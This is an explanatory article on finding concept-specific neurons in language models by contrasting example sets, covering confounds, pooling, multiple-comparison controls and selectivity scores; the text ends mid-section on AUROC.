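# Concept-specific neurons: finding them by contrasting example sets, and the limits of tying a concept to single neurons

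## What a neuron is, and what it means to call it specific to a concept

A concept-specific neuron is a unit in a neural network whose activity correlates with one recognisable property of the input. In a language model, for example, such a unit might respond to technical text, like a page from a database manual, but not to a recipe, a match report or a letter. To find units like this, researchers usually run the model on two collections of passages, one technical and one not, record the value of every unit on every passage, and pick out the units whose values differ most between the two. The concept is the property under study, and it can be anything by which people can label examples, such as being technical, being French or containing a plural. The passages that have the property (the positive examples) and those that lack it (the negative examples) together make up the contrast sets.

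### From text to the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces the pieces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291 (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers.

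Each layer has two parts, an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, which some papers call a feed-forward network). The attention block brings information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector. The MLP then works on each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the vector, so the vector after a layer equals the vector before it plus the attention output plus the MLP output. This running sum is the residual stream, and a single component of it is a hidden-state coordinate. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the sum into a score for every possible next token.

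### The gated neuron

Neurons in the strict sense sit inside the MLP. Most current models use a gated design; *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among the models with its commonest variant, SwiGLU. A gated neuron computes

activation = σ(gate·x) × (up·x)

Here x is the residual stream at the current token after a rescaling step. The dot products gate·x and up·x measure how far x points along two of the neuron's weight vectors. In SwiGLU the function σ is Swish, σ(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)), which is close to z when z is large, close to zero when z is very negative, and slightly below zero in between. The neuron then multiplies its activation by a third fixed vector, its row of the down-projection matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. The MLP output is the sum of these results over all neurons in the layer.

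A neuron can thus only add or subtract a multiple of one fixed vector, and the input determines the multiple. If gate·x is 3, Swish gives about 2.86. If up·x is 2, the activation is then about 5.7, and the neuron adds 5.7 times its output vector. If up·x is −2, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts the same amount. If gate·x is −6, Swish gives about −0.015, and the neuron contributes almost nothing whether up·x is 2 or −2.

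The sign of a neuron's activation has no meaning by itself. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that reversing both the up vector and the output vector leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. A neuron that reaches −5 on technical text could therefore be rewritten as one that reaches +5, but a search that only looks for high values will miss it. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found neurons whose negative activations mark a language, which an earlier method had missed because it considered only positive activations.

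Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, has roughly 459,000 neurons to search. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) counts 86,016 in six of its layers, or 14,336 per layer.

### Why a single coordinate might mean something

The activation of one neuron out of 14,336 may not mean anything on its own. The same vector has different coordinates in different systems of axes, and a network might spread each piece of information over all the coordinates. The case for looking at single neurons rests on the idea of a privileged basis, a set of axes that the architecture treats differently from all others.

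*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives a simple argument that the individual coordinates of a linear network's intermediate vector have no special status. If a network multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁ and the result by a matrix W₂, one can rotate the intermediate vector with a matrix O and undo the rotation before applying W₂. This can change every intermediate coordinate, but the output stays the same because xW₁OO⁻¹W₂ = xW₁W₂.

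A nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately removes this freedom. For example, the function that sets negative numbers to zero turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The axes therefore matter to the computation, and training can favor features that line up with them. The same argument applies to gated MLPs, because they apply both Swish and the multiplication coordinate by coordinate. Single neurons are therefore a sensible place to look, though any particular one may not have a clear meaning.

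In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the difference by looking for the smallest set of units in Llama 3.1 8B that would reproduce the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. The sets were about 100 times smaller with MLP activations, read before the down-projection, than with MLP outputs, read after it. They hypothesize that this is because only the activations have a privileged basis.

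Hidden-state coordinates lack this protection. Every part of the model that reads from the residual stream or adds to it does so through a matrix. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) explains that one could therefore rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices to match, and get the same function with different coordinates. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) states this as a formal proposition for an idealised class of networks.

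Real models depart somewhat from the theory. In a 200-million-parameter model, Elhage and colleagues found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer took extreme values. If the basis were arbitrary, these values should have been spread across the coordinates. They ruled out normalisation and rounding as causes and suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, because it scales its updates separately for each weight. A follow-up on LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained small models with plain stochastic gradient descent instead and found no privileged basis in the stream.

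In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested whether these coordinates carry more meaning than randomly rotated axes, using 12 models of up to three billion parameters. For each target, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word is, they picked the best-correlated coordinate on one part of the data and measured the correlation on the rest. They then repeated this after randomly rotating the axes. The original axes did slightly better for every kind of linguistic target, by 0.018 to 0.054 in correlation, but a rotation fitted to the targets did far better than either.

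Papers use the word "neuron" for both kinds of unit. The *Primer* reserves it for values after an elementwise nonlinearity. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, apply it to any single dimension of any component, so one layer of BERT base, an early transformer, has 768 neurons. De Varda and colleagues use it for a hidden-state coordinate. A reader who sees "neuron 512 of layer 12" therefore has to check which vector the number indexes before applying a result to another study.

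### Three claims in one phrase

"This neuron is specific to technical text" can mean three things: the neuron's activation separates the technical passages from the others in the contrast sets (separation), the neuron responds to technical text and little else (exclusivity), or the model uses the neuron when it handles technical text (use). A neuron may meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

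Separation is the easiest to establish. It requires activations on labelled passages and a selectivity score, which measures how well one neuron's values keep the two sets apart. The score is then computed again on passages that weren't used to choose the neuron. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) works this way. It ranks sentences by a unit's value before the nonlinearity and computes average precision, which reaches 1 when all the sentences with the concept come first. It calls the highest-scoring units "concept-selective neurons", with no further condition. "Selective neuron" is a fair name for a unit with a high score, as long as nobody takes it to describe the unit's effect on the output.

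A neuron can separate two example sets well without being exclusive to the concept. Suppose a neuron is active on 90% of technical passages and 5% of others. It would separate two sets of equal size very well. But if only 2% of ordinary text is technical, then in 1,000 ordinary passages the neuron is active on 18 technical ones and 49 others, so nearly three quarters of the passages that activate it lack the concept. Testing for exclusivity therefore requires a broad sample of text chosen without regard to the concept, including the passages on which the neuron is most active.

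*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) shows such passages for neurons of Pythia-6.9B, an open research model. For most neurons with close counterparts in other models, the five top passages shared a theme, while randomly chosen neurons from the same layers often had a mixture of unrelated passages. Five passages per neuron are only an illustration, as the paper states, but researchers commonly find such mixtures.

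A feature is any property of the input that the model represents, whether in one neuron or across many. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. For example, it might be active on error messages, place names and the word "hence".

In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. This is one possible explanation of polysemanticity, the observation that a single neuron can respond to several unrelated features. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes others.

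A polysemantic neuron fails exclusivity by definition, but it can still separate the contrast sets, and the model can still depend on it for technical text. Similarly, De Varda and colleagues point out that a hidden-state coordinate that responds to several things may still carry more information about one of them than a random direction would.

Observing a neuron's activations is not enough to show that the network uses the information they carry. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that a network represents from information that its later steps use, and cites cases where a classifier can read a property from the activations although the task does not require it. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) notes that a neuron can be highly active for a language yet matter little to the model's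 predictions in that language. Activations also don't show whether a neuron strengthens or weakens the signal it detects. Across 12 models, Gerstner and Schütze found that neurons in early and middle layers tend to add more of the direction they detect, whereas those in later layers tend to remove it, so a late neuron that responds to technical text may well be weakening that signal.

Researchers test whether a model uses a neuron by changing the neuron's activation. They may ablate the neuron, replacing its activation with zero, its mean, or its value on another input. They may also steer the model by setting or scaling activations to change the output in a chosen way. Both methods need a comparison, because any disturbance may do some harm to the model's output.

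Shilov and colleagues made these comparisons for six neurons, in six layers of Llama-3.1-8B, that raise the probability of words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", setting the six to zero shifted the predictions by a median Kullback–Leibler divergence of 4.99 (a measure of the distance between two probability distributions, zero when they agree). Zeroing six random neurons changed almost nothing. When the researchers kept the six, along with four neurons that are important on a large share of all prompts, and zeroed every other neuron in those layers, the median divergence was 0.053. This is strong evidence that the model uses the six neurons as a group, but removing any one of them did almost no damage.

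### From the sentiment neuron to searches of whole models

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) reported the best-known early example of a concept-specific unit in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a recurrent network to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network reads text step by step and carries forward a state of 4,096 units, so its units are not MLP neurons in the sense used here. They then trained a classifier on the final state to tell positive reviews from negative ones, using a penalty that drives most weights to zero, and found that much of the classifier's weight was on one unit.

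A simple threshold on that unit classified film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. When Radford and colleagues held the unit at +1 or −1, the network generated favourable or unfavourable reviews respectively, although the unfavourable ones sometimes contained a friendly sentence. These results are evidence that the sentiment neuron both separates favourable from unfavourable reviews and affects the network's output.

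They concluded that this one number held nearly everything the network retained about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, showed that this went too far. Removing the unit barely hurt a sentiment classifier, and the classifier did better with 100 random units than with that unit alone. Their test concerns what a classifier can recover from the network, so it doesn't contradict the steering result. It does show that even if one neuron is sufficient, the same information may also be found elsewhere in the network.

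In the years after this chance discovery, researchers developed systematic ways to find such neurons. The survey by Sajjad and colleagues describes methods that rank every neuron against a labelled concept, train a classifier and inspect its weights, or ablate neurons and observe how the predictions change. In 2023 Bills and colleagues tried to describe neurons in bulk by having GPT-4 write short explanations of neurons in the much smaller GPT-2. According to Keller and Eisenmann, the explanations tracked the actual activations well for more than 1,000 neurons but failed for the vast majority. Such results, and polysemanticity in particular, led much of the field towards dictionary features, which are units that researchers train separately to re-express a layer in a more interpretable form.

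Work from 2026 has returned to using neurons as the unit of study. With an improved method of estimating each neuron's contribution, Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 MLP neurons to reproduce the verb-agreement behaviour almost fully, which is about as few units as with dictionary features. Shilov and colleagues searched for groups of neurons without starting from a labelled concept. They recorded which neurons contributed most to the prediction on each of ten million prompts, grouped neurons that repeatedly appeared together, and tested the groups by ablation on new prompts. They found thousands of groups, and on 10.3% of the new prompts a group accounted for the contribution of at least one layer.

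Most of the listed examples are narrow, such as a plural ending, a closing parenthesis, or the phrase "each other". The example closest to technical writing is a group of 11 neurons that completes commands in LaTeX, a typesetting language used for mathematics. Without these neurons, the model predicts a second backslash after the first instead of completing the command "\bar".

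## Building the two example sets

In a search for neurons that respond to technical writing, any property that differs between the two example sets can make a neuron look selective.

### What a naive pair varies

A quick way to build contrast sets is to use 200 abstracts of scientific papers as positive examples and 200 extracts from novels as negative ones. The two sets differ in how technical they are, but also in many other ways. These other differences are called confounds because they go along with the concept without being part of it.

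| Difference | Abstracts | Fiction | A way to even it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Mostly 150 to 250 words | Depends on where the extract ends | Cut every passage to the same number of tokens |
| Digits and symbols | Percentages, units, formulas | Few | Add non-technical text full of numbers, such as match reports |
| Rare words | Specialist terms | Mostly everyday words | Add non-technical text with unusual words |
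| Punctuation | Brackets, colons, hyphens | Quotation marks | Leave out dialogue |
| Formatting | One block of text | Short paragraphs | Strip line breaks and markup from both sets |
| Topic | Proteins, algorithms | Families, journeys | Cover the same topics in both sets |
| Source | One archive with its own conventions | A few publishers | Take both kinds of text from each source |

A neuron that detects quotation marks would separate these sets almost perfectly, with low values on the technical side.

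Length alone can mislead a classifier. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) describes a fake-news detector trained on fake articles that averaged 117 words and real ones that averaged 35. On a second collection, where both kinds averaged 160 to 170 words, the detector labelled almost everything fake. Length probably caused this, though the collections also differed in other ways. *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts* (2026), a brain-imaging study, found that long descriptions of pictures predicted activity in a place-selective brain region better than short captions did. When the texts were the same length, the captions did better in every region tested.

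In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured how well a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a concept from activations, can detect the concept from correlated properties alone. In an image model, they trained a probe to recognise a concept such as "horse" and collected 50 pictures without a horse that the probe wrongly flagged. They then trained a second probe to distinguish these from other pictures without horses. Across 148 concepts, the second probes detected the concept in new pictures with 74% accuracy, although none of their training pictures contained it. Standard probes reached 81%, and guessing would give 50%.

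### Matching topics and sources

A better design starts with a labelling rule that doesn't mention surface properties. For example, a passage might count as technical if it assumes specialist knowledge and explains how something works or how to do something. Two people can apply the rule without seeing any activations and drop any passages they disagree on.

The next step is to find both kinds of text on each topic. For databases, this could be a manual page and a news story about a data leak; for medicine, a dosing guideline and a patient's memoir; for bicycles, a workshop manual and a touring diary. Ideally, each source also supplies both kinds. A cycling forum, for example, has detailed repair instructions as well as complaints about the weather.

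Some of the negative examples should contain the vocabulary of the positive ones. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, used company reports and news articles labelled for environmental, social and governance content. For each subject, 500 of the 2,000 sentences had been chosen by keyword, whether or not they were about that subject. "Green", for example, may describe a traffic light.

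They also trained a classifier on word and word-pair counts alone. For governance, it reached 85.6% accuracy, compared with 86.4% for the best probe of a language model's activations. A researcher can run the same check on technical text before examining the model's neurons. If word counts separate the sets perfectly, a neuron that separates them may be detecting a few words.

If the two sets come from different sources, a probe can learn to tell the sources apart instead of detecting the concept. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared paper abstracts with Reddit posts for academic tone, and documentation of Python code with Reddit posts for code documentation. Agarwal presents the use of separate domains as a guard against learning the domain instead of the concept. But if all the documentation comes from one place and all the negatives from Reddit, a probe can succeed by recognising Reddit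 posts. Probes for code documentation had an AUROC of about 0.95, but this doesn't show how much of their success was due to the source. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive passage scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, and chance is 0.5.

### Rewriting the same content

To hold topic and source constant, a researcher can write a plain version of a technical passage. The two versions then cover the same subject and, with some care, have the same length. The remaining differences are the wording and any habits of whoever wrote the plain version.

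Those habits can be strong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) examined sentences that people had written to agree with, contradict or be neutral towards a given sentence. The phrase "nobody is" appeared only in contradictions, probably because negating a sentence is an easy way to contradict it. Language models that write examples can leave similar clues. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists such failures as including "teaching" among the clues for the word "teacher" and contrasting a positive list of nouns with a negative list of prose definitions. It helps to use several writers and to rewrite the technical passages as well, so that neither set consists of originals.

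Agarwal built rewritten pairs for seven concepts, including hedging and causation. Rules removed or replaced the marker words, such as "because", and kept the two versions within 25 tokens of each other. Probes did no better than chance for five of the seven concepts, which Agarwal attributes to a limit in what the models represent.

The mean score for causation was 0.39, further below 0.5 than chance would readily produce with about 700 training passages per class. Another possible explanation is the way the test split the data. If a passage is in the training set and its near-identical rewrite is in the test set, the probe will tend to give the rewrite its partner's label, which is always wrong. Both members of a pair should therefore be in the same set. Removing a few connectives from a passage of 300 to 500 tokens may also change it too little for the effect to show in a single summary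 vector.

### Minimal pairs and the Qwen3 study

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one small respect, such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". *BLiMP* (2019) contains 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each, which a program generated from grammar templates. COMPS, another collection of minimal pairs, tests knowledge about concepts. It has 49,340 English pairs covering four types of conceptual relationship, according to *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024).

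Minimal pairs remove almost all differences in topic, source and formatting. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) points out that they still need to be controlled for length and word frequency. That paper also criticises BLiMP's templates for producing implausible sentences with little structural variety. A neuron that separates 1,000 pairs from one template may therefore be responding to a pattern that is rare in ordinary text.

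In 2025, *Neuron-Level Linguistic Selectivity in LLMs via Minimal Pairs* used both collections to search Qwen3, an open model. The method records every neuron's activation at the last token of each sentence. For each neuron, it pairs the activations on acceptable sentences with those on their unacceptable partners and computes a correlation-based score of how reliably its activation distinguishes the two. It then averages the scores within each layer and clusters neurons from the layers where the average peaks.

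The curve had strong peaks in early layers for syntax and word forms. Its peaks for conceptual knowledge and for phenomena that involve both syntax and meaning were in the middle to late layers. Some clusters of the most sensitive neurons covered several domains, and others covered only one.

The method trains no classifier, so it avoids the risk that a classifier learns the task by itself. It is still hard to draw conclusions about single neurons from the layer pattern, because a high layer average can come from many neurons that respond weakly or from a few that respond strongly. If the two sentences of a pair end in different words, a neuron in an early layer can also distinguish them by the last word alone, which could contribute to the early peaks. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, found that word identity also distorts measures of superposition.

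Technical writing has no true minimal pairs, because making a passage technical usually takes more than one word. The closest equivalent might be "the patient had a myocardial infarction" and "the patient had a heart attack". These sentences mean the same thing, but the first contains rarer words that split into more tokens. Matching them for rarity would mean giving up the technical term, since rare words are partly what makes writing technical. A researcher therefore has to decide whether rare words are part of the concept or a confound.

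Very broad contrasts have the opposite problem because they change several properties at once. For example, *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) found language units by comparing sentences with lists of non-words, which differ in vocabulary, grammar and meaning.

### From a passage to one number per neuron

A passage of 100 tokens gives 100 activations for each neuron, but most selectivity scores need one value per passage. Reducing these activations to one value is called pooling. Common choices are the activation at the last token, the mean, the maximum, and the share of tokens where the activation exceeds a threshold.

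The method used to summarize a neuron's activations across a passage can reverse a comparison. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 8 on a single-token term in a 100-token technical passage and 0 on every other token. On a non-technical passage of the same length, its activation is 0.1 throughout. The maximum is 8 for the technical passage and 0.1 for the non-technical one. The means are 0.08 and 0.1, so the non-technical passage ranks higher. With a threshold of 1, the shares of active tokens are 1% and 0%. Using only the last token gives 0 for the technical passage and 0.1 for the non-technical one, unless the term comes at the end.

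Each rule has its own weakness:

- The last token can draw on the whole passage through attention, but its activation also depends on how the passage ends. A full stop and the middle of a sentence put the model in different situations. Ending every passage with the same words removes this difference, though the choice of words then matters. In tests by Hazenoot and colleagues, accuracy of last-token probes varied by 3 to 5 points across seven such framings.
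- The mean dilutes a concept that appears in only a few sentences. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) tracked ambition through stories in Llama-3-8B. Probe outputs at individual words rose and fell with the concept, whereas those for a running mean lost the pattern.
- The maximum tends to grow with length. If a neuron has a 1% chance of becoming active on any token, independently of the others, it becomes active at least once in 63% of 100-token passages and 98% of 400-token passages.
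- The share of active tokens ignores how strong the activations are and depends on the threshold.

The maximum, or a share that counts only positive values, also misses neurons that respond to the concept with negative activations. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* found that models use negative values before the nonlinearity to tell similar inputs apart. Recording the minimum as well, or counting large values of either sign, covers these neurons.

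Hazenoot and colleagues found that the best pooling rule depended on the concept and the task. Their best probe for environmental sentences used the last token, while the best ones for social and governance sentences used the maximum. To test whether probes could measure how much of a text was about a concept, they built ten-sentence paragraphs with different numbers of concept sentences and compared probe scores with those numbers. Mean pooling gave rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.93, compared with 0.61 to 0.89 for the pooling rule that had been best at classifying single sentences.

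Whether the last token or the mean works better also depends on the model. Over 17 concepts, Agarwal found that the last token did slightly better than the mean in Llama-3.1-8B (0.777 against 0.767) but worse in Mistral-7B (0.751 against 0.768). The first token was at chance in every model, because these models process text from left to right and the first position contains nothing about what follows. The maximum did worse than both the mean and the last token in all three models. It also did worse than the last token in every comparison in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), but that study fitted its directions at the last token, which put the maximum at a disadvantage.

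All these comparisons used probes that combine many hidden-state coordinates. The rules may rank differently for single MLP neurons, so it makes sense to try several and choose among them before looking at the final test passages.

### How many neurons succeed by luck

Among the 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers of 14,336), some will separate small sets even if the labels are meaningless.

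Take eight positive and eight negative passages and assign the labels at random. A neuron ranks the 16 passages by activation. There are C(16, 8) = 12,870 equally likely ways to choose which eight passages are positive, and in only one of them do the positives fill the top eight places. Ignoring ties, the chance that a given neuron separates the sets perfectly in this direction is therefore 1/12,870. Across the model,

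458,752 / 12,870 ≈ 36

neurons do so by luck. Counting neurons that put all the positives at the bottom as well, the expected number is about 71. These are averages. Neurons that behave alike succeed or fail together, so one random labelling may produce very few and another several hundred.

With 20 passages on each side, the number of labellings rises to about 138 billion, and the expected number of perfect neurons in one direction falls to about 0.000003. But there are 400 ways to pair a positive passage with a negative one, and by luck about one neuron in the model would still rank the positive passage higher in at least 358 of them. The best of 458,752 neurons could therefore reach an AUROC of about 0.9 by chance.

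Matched pairs need a separate calculation if the test only checks whether a neuron's activation is higher on the positive member of each pair. With eight pairs, a neuron has a 1/2⁸, or 1/256, chance of passing on every pair by luck, and the expected number of neurons that do so is 1,792. With 20 pairs, the expected number is about 0.4.

Larger sets don't remove confounds. If the positives are abstracts and the negatives are extracts from novels, the comparison will pick out neurons that respond to the quotation marks in dialogue, and using 2,000 passages of each will only identify those neurons with more confidence.

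### Shuffled labels and corrections for many tests

To estimate how many neurons pass the cut-off by chance, a researcher can shuffle the labels and repeat the search with the same pooling rule, score and cut-off. If the real labels give 300 neurons above the cut-off and shuffled labels usually give 40, most of the 300 are probably not due to chance. If the passages are matched, the researcher should shuffle labels within each pair, and extracts from the same document should keep a common label. Otherwise the shuffled data lack the structure of the real data and give a misleading baseline.

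The shuffle can rule out a property as the explanation for a result only if it preserves that property. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, looked at neurons that the concepts "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" had in common. Of these, 42% were also selective for "animal". The figure was 0.6% when they matched "animal" with a random mixture of concepts instead, and 8% when they matched it with a coherent group from another domain, such as clothes. The last comparison is the most demanding because its concepts are also related to one another.

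Shuffling the labels doesn't reveal confounds. It breaks the labels' link to both passage length and technicality, so a neuron that responds to length passes the test easily.

Instead of shuffling, one can calculate a p-value for each neuron, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme if the labels were meaningless. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual limit of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0000001 for Llama 3.1 8B. In a two-sided rank-based test, even a neuron that separates the sets perfectly can't get below this limit with eight passages per set; at least 14 are needed. Holm's method, which Hazenoot and colleagues used for their twelve combinations of model and subject, relaxes the limit after each significant result.

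Trained probes need a further control because they can memorise words. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) therefore also tested its probes on control tasks, which assign arbitrary labels to words. A good probe does well on the real task and badly on the control task.

### Testing on passages that played no part in the choice

The highest scores in a large search are partly luck, so a neuron scores better on the passages used to choose it than it would on new ones. In the meaningless eight-against-eight example, the 36 lucky neurons have perfect scores on the original passages but would score about 0.5 on new ones. Probes with many inputs overfit in the same way. With 50 examples on each side, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' probes separated the training pictures perfectly for all 148 concepts, but their average accuracy on new pictures was the 81% mentioned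 above.

Every choice, including the pooling rule, the cut-off and the number of neurons, should be made before the final test. When Hazenoot and colleagues chose the cut-off for one of their methods on the test sentences, its accuracy rose by 1.3 percentage points on average and by 3.8 in the worst case. Passages that appear in both the training and the test data cause a similar problem. Agarwal found and removed 87 of them.

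Finding the same neurons with different samples of sentences is a useful sign, but it doesn't replace a test on new text. Fedzechkina and colleagues generated sentences about each concept, half as stories and half as factual descriptions, and drew negative examples from sentences about other concepts. They repeated the selection on eight random samples in GPT-2, and pairs of the resulting neuron sets overlapped by about 0.8 (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either). Using more than 300 positive sentences made little difference. Doubling the negatives from 1,000 to 2,000 lowered the overlap at strict cut-offs, possibly because more of the negatives mentioned the target concept. But all the samples came from the same pool of sentences, so a confound in the pool would lead to the same neurons every time.

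The test passages should come from new sources and topics. If a researcher chose the neurons using manuals and news stories about databases, medicine and bicycles, the test could use textbooks and interviews about beekeeping and tax law. A neuron whose AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.6 on these passages probably depended on something particular to the first collection.

*The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) tested whether directions for sentiment and political leaning generalise to new topics. It found the 20 main directions of variation in activations on sentences that expressed the concept, leaving out one topic. It measured how much of the difference between opposite poles, such as positive and negative sentiment, these directions captured on the omitted topic. In all 40 combinations of model, concept, layer and pooling rule, they captured more than directions from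 neutral sentences on the same topics did. The controls matched topics and sample sizes but not wording. Technical text would show a similar gap even on an omitted topic, because phrases such as "the following steps" appear in manuals on any subject.

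## Scoring each neuron by how well it separates the sets

Once every passage has one value per neuron, different selectivity scores can pick different neurons from the same data. Take three invented neurons and their activations on four technical and four non-technical passages:

| Neuron | Technical passages | Non-technical passages |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.2, 1.9, 2.1 | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 |
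| B | 0, 0, 0, 12 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| C | −3.0, −3.2, −2.9, −3.1 | 0, 0.1, −0.1, 0 |

Neuron A is active on everything, but about twice as active on technical text. Neuron B is active on only one passage. Neuron C stays near zero on ordinary text and is strongly negative on technical text. The three neurons rate as follows on six common scores. For the last two scores, a low value means high selectivity.

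| Score | What it measures | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | How far the average activation moves | 1.05 | 3.00 | −3.05 |
| Effect size | The same distance relative to the neuron's usual variation | 9.7 | 0.71 | −28.2 |
| AUROC | How often a technical passage has the higher value | 1.0 | 0.625 | 0 |
| Average precision | How technical the top of the ranking is | 1.0 | 0.625 | 0.37 |
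| Activation-probability entropy | How evenly positive values are spread over the classes | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Overlap | How far the two sets share the same values | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

### Difference of means

The simplest score is

difference = mean on technical passages − mean on non-technical passages

For neuron A, the difference in average activation between the sets is 2.05 − 1.00 = 1.05. By absolute size, the order is C (3.05), B (3.00), A (1.05). This ranking shows which neuron's average activation changes most between the sets. The differences also show how large a natural change is, which is useful to know before setting activations by hand.

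Neuron B's rank depends on one passage. If the researcher had picked a different fourth passage, its score might have been zero.

The scale of an activation is also arbitrary. If we multiply a gated neuron's up vector by 10 and divide its output vector by 10, its activations become ten times larger, but the model's output stays the same. This change would raise neuron A's score to 10.5 and move it to the top of the list. Multiplying each difference by the length of the neuron's output vector removes the problem, since the two changes cancel. The result measures how much more the neuron adds to the residual stream on one set than on the other.

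### Dividing by the spread

The effect size known as Cohen's d compares the difference with how much the neuron varies within each set:

d = difference / s

Here s is the pooled standard deviation, a combined measure of the spread inside the two sets. It is about 0.11 for neurons A and C and 4.2 for neuron B. The order, again by absolute size, is now C (28.2), A (9.7), B (0.71). Rescaling a neuron's activations changes the difference and the spread by the same factor, so d stays the same.

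The t statistic divides the difference by its standard error instead:

t = difference / √(s₊²/n₊ + s₋²/n₋)

where s₊ and s₋ are the standard deviations in the positive and negative sets and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of passages. It gives 13.7 for A, 1.0 for B and −39.9 for C. With sets of equal size, t and d always rank neurons in the same order, but t grows with the number of passages. A neuron with a d of 0.3 has a t of 0.4 with four passages per set and 4.2 with 400. A large t is therefore evidence that a difference exists, which may still be too small to matter.

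Both scores can be high for neurons that barely activate. If a neuron's activation is about 0.0012 on technical passages and 0.0010 on others, with a standard deviation of 0.00001, its d is 20. Adding a small constant to the denominator prevents this.

These scores are also low for neurons that respond to only one kind of technical writing. Suppose neuron B detects program code, and one technical passage in four contains some. The neuron separates code from everything else, but it stays at zero on most technical passages, and the few large values increase the spread.

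### A neuron for medical text in GPT-2

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues used a related score to label neurons. One of their examples comes close to a technical-text neuron: it is active on medical text, such as abstracts from PubMed (a database of biomedical papers), but not on other text.

"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" looked for neurons that recur across models instead of starting with a concept. It compared five GPT-2 models that had the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Each model was run on 100 million tokens from the Pile, a collection of text from many sources. For each neuron in one model, the study found the neuron in each of the others whose activation correlated with it most. It then subtracted the best correlation obtained with random mixtures of a layer's neurons, which is the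 level expected if individual neurons had no special status.

Of the 98,304 neurons in a medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 had an average excess correlation above 0.5. Gurnee and colleagues called these neurons universal and expected them to be easier to interpret. The inputs to these neurons' nonlinearity were usually negative and occasionally strongly positive, which is consistent with each neuron responding to one uncommon feature.

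To find out what the universal neurons responded to, they wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test labels every token as having a property or not and calculates how much of the neuron's variance the label accounts for:

variance explained = 1 − [(1 − β)·var(v | y = 0) + β·var(v | y = 1)] / var(v)

Here v is the activation, y is the label and β is the share of tokens with the property. The score is 1 if the label fully determines the activation and 0 if the label makes no difference to its average. In the worked example, it is 0.97 for neuron A, 0.14 for B and 0.996 for C, so the neurons rank in the same order as they do by effect size.

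This score depends on how common the property is. Suppose a neuron's average activation is 1 higher on labelled tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. The label explains 50% of the variance if half the tokens have it, but only 4% if one token in 100 does.

For contexts and topics, the researchers used the names of the Pile's sources as labels, plus topics they had labelled by hand. Comparing a neuron across many kinds of text tests exclusivity better than using a single negative set. But from source names alone, we can't tell whether a neuron responds to medicine, for example, or to the way people write abstracts.

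The only evidence for the medical neuron is its activations. The study's interventions were on neurons with other roles, such as changing how confident the model's predictions are, so we don't know whether GPT-2 uses the medical neuron to predict medical text.

A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that universal neurons mostly stay universal as training continues. Zeroing them changed the model's predictions, but zeroing all the other neurons had little effect. The second result is surprising if the other neurons make up more than 95% of the total, as they did in the earlier study. The experiment tested universal neurons as a group, so it doesn't show what any particular one does.

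### AUROC

AUROC compares every positive passage with every negative one:

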